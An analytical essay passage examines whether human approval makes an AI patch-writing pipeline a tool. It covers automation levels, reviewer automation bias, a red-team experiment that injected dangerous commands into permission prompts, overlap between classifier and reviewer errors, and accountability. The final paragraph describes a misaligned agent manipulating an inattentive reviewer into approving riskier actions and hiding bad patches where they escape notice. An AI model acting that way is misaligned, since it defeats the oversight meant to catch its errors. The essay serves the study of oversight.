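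Drexler warns that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", and an arbitrarily capable model could fill any or all of the roles. The utility's patch generator may understand the login server better than the engineer who approves its work. The protection comes from keeping the roles independent. This is harder when one language model judges another's patches, as in CodeMender, because the two may share the same weaknesses.

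The model also supports the word "tool" less than it first seems to. Drexler calls the systems that carry out plans agents, and the critics can be AI systems too. He claims that no single system should do everything. If the utility replaced its engineer with a second AI, the result could still be an open agency, so anyone who calls the pipeline a tool has to show what the person contributes.

### Consent, veto and planning

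Engineers have graded human involvement since at least *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Its ten levels of automation run from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. The middle levels, in the wording reprinted in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020), correspond to different ways of running the utility's pipeline.

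| Level | What the computer does | At the utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Three patches pass, and the engineer picks one and installs it |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The engineer receives only the best patch and installs it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | The engineer clicks "approve" and a script installs the patch |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | A script installs the patch at midnight unless the engineer objects |
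| 7 | Acts, then informs the human | A script installs the patch and emails the engineer |

A vendor could plausibly describe any of levels 3 to 6 as human oversight, but levels 5 and 6 lead to different results if the engineer is ill and never sees the message. At level 5 the old server keeps running, while at level 6 the new patch goes live. The timed veto at level 6 may still be the better choice when attackers are already exploiting the flaw, because waiting for an answer would leave the server exposed all night. However, a utility that chooses it can no longer claim that nothing takes effect without a person's approval.

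A single scale also doesn't show which part of the work the computer is doing. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore rates automation separately for acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. In the baseline, people supply the information, the model and the test bench do most of the analysis, the bench and the engineer share the decision, and the engineer acts. An approval step restricts only the decision and the action. A system that spends three days mapping a network before it asks for approval has already automated most of the information gathering and analysis.

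Shneiderman treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, so more of one need not mean less of the other, and he wants designers to aim for a high level of both. People who use a camera or a lift appreciate its automation but still think of themselves as operating it. This is a natural defence of calling even a very capable pipeline a tool. But Shneiderman wants people to steer and adjust their devices, and an engineer who can only accept or reject a finished patch has much less control than that.

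A more recent scale seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An agent whose user only approves is at level 4, the second-highest level of autonomy. It plans and does the work, and involves the user only when it cannot continue alone, for example because it needs a password or a signature for a consequential action. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates the risk of companies' in-house agents, has adopted the scale. The labels are easy to confuse because *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents this scale alongside another in which the "consultant" is the AI, not the user.

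Requiring approval does not put the baseline at level 4, though, because an agent at level 1 also waits for approval before carrying out its suggestions. The levels differ in who plans. The utility's engineers decide how the baseline job will proceed, so they are closer to operators than to approvers. If the system chose its own steps for three days and then submitted a patch, the same engineer would be an approver, even though the approval step had not changed. A system in which a person approves every patch could therefore be near either end of the scale.

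Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency. Autonomy is how much a system's designers intend it to run without its user, while agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Requiring approval reduces a system's autonomy, and taking away its tools reduces its agency. They point out that the autonomy level alone can mislead people about risk, because an agent that can earn money unaided is about as dangerous as one that needs a single click from its user to do so.

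The test of autonomy they propose fits poorly with this distinction. An evaluator first runs the agent without help and rates it level 5 if it succeeds, adding human involvement only if it fails. A patch generator that worked well unaided would get the top rating even if the utility never let it install anything. The rating would show what the system could do without a person, which is useful to know, but not how much autonomy the utility has given it.

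### Whether the yes is informed

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system produces with too little scrutiny. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured something close to it. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with Claude Code, which asked their permission before running commands. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.)

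The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time. They refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. This figure alone is weak evidence, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users' efforts to avoid the requests are better evidence. About 62 per cent of users have at some point bypassed permissions or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed. *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, a report by Digital Watch on an earlier Anthropic study, adds that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. These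 users have partly switched from approving actions in advance to supervising the agent as it works.

The 13.6 per cent figure may not apply directly to the utility. Anthropic published it to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, and the testers were not protecting their own systems and were judging single commands in the middle of other work. The engineer judges a finished patch, which is more like the plans that Claude Code sometimes submits before it begins. Users reject 39 per cent of those plans. They may often just prefer a different approach, so we can't tell how many dangerous plans they would catch, but they do seem to read plans more closely than commands.

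Similarly, according to the human-factors standard in the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003), designers should give people an active part in the work because they cannot stay aware of a system's state by watching passively. The utility could ask its engineer, before opening the patch, to write down where the fault is and what a proper repair must change. The engineer would then be less likely to accept a length check merely because it looks sensible.

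Anthropic's alternative to asking for permission is a classifier that automatically blocks commands it flags as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89 per cent of the commands in the experiment. Anthropic made it the default for many customers in August 2026, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. If human approval made a system a tool, the new default would have made Claude Code less of a tool, even though it made Claude Code safer by Anthropic's measurements.

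### How much a reviewer adds

In 2012 Yudkowsky could not work out precisely how much people gain from having a human approve an AI's suggestions. A utility can calculate that gain, at least for ordinary mistakes.

In the earlier example of a bench that accepts 5 per cent of wrong patches, 83 per cent of the accepted patches were correct. With ten times as many patches, the model writes 1,000, of which 800 are wrong, and the engineer receives 240, of which 40 are wrong. If the engineer approves every correct patch and a fraction *b* of the wrong ones, the share of approved patches that are correct is

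200 / (200 + 40*b*).

An engineer who approves 90 per cent of the wrong patches lets 36 through and raises the share of approved patches that are correct only to 85 per cent, while one who approves 20 per cent lets 8 through and raises it to 96 per cent. Either way, the utility can truthfully say that a named person approved every patch. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86 per cent of the dangerous commands, and an engineer who approved wrong patches at that rate would also raise the share only to about 85 per cent.

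The utility can sometimes detect careless review from the approval rate. The careless engineer approves 236 of the 240 patches (98 per cent), and four rejections cannot have removed all forty wrong patches. The careful engineer approves 208 (87 per cent). But a lower approval rate does not guarantee careful review, since rejecting patches at random would on average leave the share of correct patches among those approved at 83 per cent.

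A better method is to hide some known bad patches in the queue, as the vendor did with commands, and block any that the engineer approves from reaching the server. The utility would need a fair number of them, because if the engineer approved 18 out of 20, the true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent.

### When the bench and the reviewer miss the same things

The calculation uses the engineer's error rate on patches that passed the bench. An error rate measured on wrong patches in general could be far too low. Suppose the engineer approves 20 per cent of all wrong patches, or 160 of the 800. If the engineer's mistakes were independent of the bench's, the engineer would approve about 8 of the 40 wrong patches that passed the bench. But all 40 could be among the 160. Review would then remove none of them, and the share of correct patches would stay at 83 per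 cent.

Engineers will probably miss some of the same faults that the tests miss. If the engineer helped to write the tests, an attack route that the tests omit is probably one the engineer won't look for. Engineers may also read a patch more quickly when it has passed every test. The wrong patches that remain are often neat guards near the crash, like those in the 1Password study. If the vendor trained the model on engineers' approvals, its mistakes may have become harder for engineers to see.

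Anthropic's figures show this kind of overlap. The testers were less likely to refuse a dangerous command if the classifier had missed it too. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those, or about 5 per cent. They refused 137 of the 937 that it blocked, or about 15 per cent. If the two sets of mistakes had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116, although a count as small as 6 makes this comparison uncertain. Requiring both the classifier and a tester to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

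The utility can reduce the overlap by adding something to the review that the bench lacks, such as a reviewer who didn't write the tests or a second working attack. A second reading of the same patch with the same test log is likely to help less.

### Review in Patch the Planet

In June 2026, Trail of Bits and OpenAI began Patch the Planet, a programme that uses AI to find and fix flaws in widely used open-source software. Trail of Bits' engineers check what the models report, and each project's maintainers then decide what to merge. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports that the first week covered 19 projects and produced 64 pull requests and 37 merged patches. Many of the other patches were still under way, so these figures don't give a rejection rate.

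The programme shows that the approval step reveals little about what comes before it. In one case, Trail of Bits privately reported a group of flaws to the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web connections. The maintainers used the reports as information and wrote and merged all eight fixes themselves within hours, which is a very clear case of tool use.

In another case, engineers told the model GPT-5.5-Cyber to find remotely exploitable bugs in a heavily reviewed C library, without telling it how. It built a fuzzing laboratory in less than a day rather than reading through the source code. It compiled several versions of the library, collected starting inputs from the existing tests and wrote test programs for a dozen entry points. One of these programs simulated an overloaded operating system to push the library into states that earlier testing had not reached. Trail of Bits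 estimates that the same work would have taken one of its specialists two to three weeks. The model chose its own steps throughout, though people decided what happened to its findings.

Trail of Bits also concluded that finding bugs is now the easy part. People still have to confirm each report, correct its severity and produce a patch that a maintainer will accept, and too many AI-generated reports can overwhelm them. Without guidance, the models tend to rate every flaw as critical. Project-specific documentation helped a great deal because it specified which behaviour the maintainers regard as a vulnerability. This kind of filtering leaves reviewers with fewer and better reports, so their approval is better informed.

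### What CISA and its partners ask for

The American cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart recommend more than a signature in their guidance for the industrial control systems that run dams, power plants and water treatment works. They wrote the guidance with several foreign agencies and other American ones, including the NSA (2025), which announced it on 3 December 2025.

*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from CISA and ASD's ACSC, advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop. If an AI system only makes recommendations, as the baseline does, operators can put those recommendations through their existing change-management process. If the AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before anyone notices it, so operators should set safety thresholds or use other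 sensor readings to trigger human intervention. The agencies also think language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these environments.

The agencies recognise that a person in the loop can be ineffective. Staff who depend on AI may miss whatever the AI misses, and may forget how to run the equipment by hand. The agencies therefore want operators to train staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as separate sensors or their own senses. They also want operators to know what share of a system's alarms are false. At the utility, a technician might check a reported pump fault by listening to the pump.

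This advice depends mainly on whether the AI recommends or controls, and the agencies apply it to AI agents as well as simpler models. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe AI systems as tools and state that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. The operator bears that responsibility whether or not the system plans its own work.

### Whom people hold responsible

The conclusion that "the person acts" is partly a claim about responsibility, and psychologists have tested how people assign it. In March 2026, Carro and Lagnado, in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants short stories in which a user and an AI contribute to the hacking of bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each had caused the losses.

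When the user told the AI to make money by hacking banks, participants gave the user an average rating of 82 and the AI 62. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose hacking, the user's rating was 51 and the AI's was 80. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant difference. The ratings depended on who had chosen the means, and in a patching pipeline the model usually chooses them.

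None of the stories included an approval step. The closest one reversed the roles, with an AI telling a person to make money by hacking banks and the person doing it. Participants rated the person at 83 and the AI at 57. An engineer who installs a patch that a model wrote is in a similar position, except that the person in the story knew the act was a crime, while an engineer who approves a faulty patch doesn't know about the fault. A useful follow-up would have the AI propose the harmful plan and the user approve it, and would tell some participants that the user had read the plan and others that the user had not.

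A further experiment casts doubt on the idea that separating the roles will keep people accountable. Carro and Lagnado described the AI to some participants as two components, a language model that planned and an "agentic tool" that carried out the plan. In the version where the AI chose the means, the user's average rating fell from 51 to 25. Adding the company that developed the AI also lowered the user's rating in that version, but hardly changed the AI's. A utility that presents its pipeline as separate parts may therefore lead people to hold its staff less responsible.

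Carro and Lagnado describe people's intuitions about blame and do not claim that blame should follow them. These intuitions matter in practice because courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm. The two ratings didn't have to add up to 100, and in several stories both were well above 50. People evidently think both parties can be responsible, so holding the engineer responsible for an installation doesn't settle whether the software is an agent.

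### Limiting a system without changing its kind

Suppose both premises hold at the utility, so that nothing reaches the server without approval and the engineer is careful, well informed and unlikely to repeat the bench's mistakes. It still doesn't follow that the system only advises. An architect needs the client's signature and usually a building permit, and either the client or the authority can stop the project. These approvals limit what gets built, but they don't make the architect a tool. A lack of approval doesn't make something an agent either, since a pocket calculator is still a tool when nobody checks its answers.

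The same engineer could approve patches from the memoryless generator and from a system that plans its own work. Neither could change the live server without approval, but only the second would choose subgoals, revise its plan and decide when it had finished. It would do all this before the approval step, so requiring approval would not remove the difference between the two systems.

Someone could reply that "tool" describes how people use a system. On Karnofsky's test, the whole pipeline is a tool because a person decides whether to execute its output. That is a reasonable use of the word, as long as everyone understands that it describes how the pipeline is currently used. The utility could change that in an afternoon by giving an installation script the engineer's credentials, and any part of the safety case that relied on the earlier arrangement would no longer hold.

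The kind of system affects how much protection approval gives. Planting bad patches in the queue tests how well the engineer catches ordinary mistakes. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned agent could exploit an inattentive user and gradually persuade them to approve riskier actions. Such an agent would put its bad patches where the engineer was least likely to notice them, so an engineer who caught 80 per cent of the planted patches might catch almost none of the agent's.
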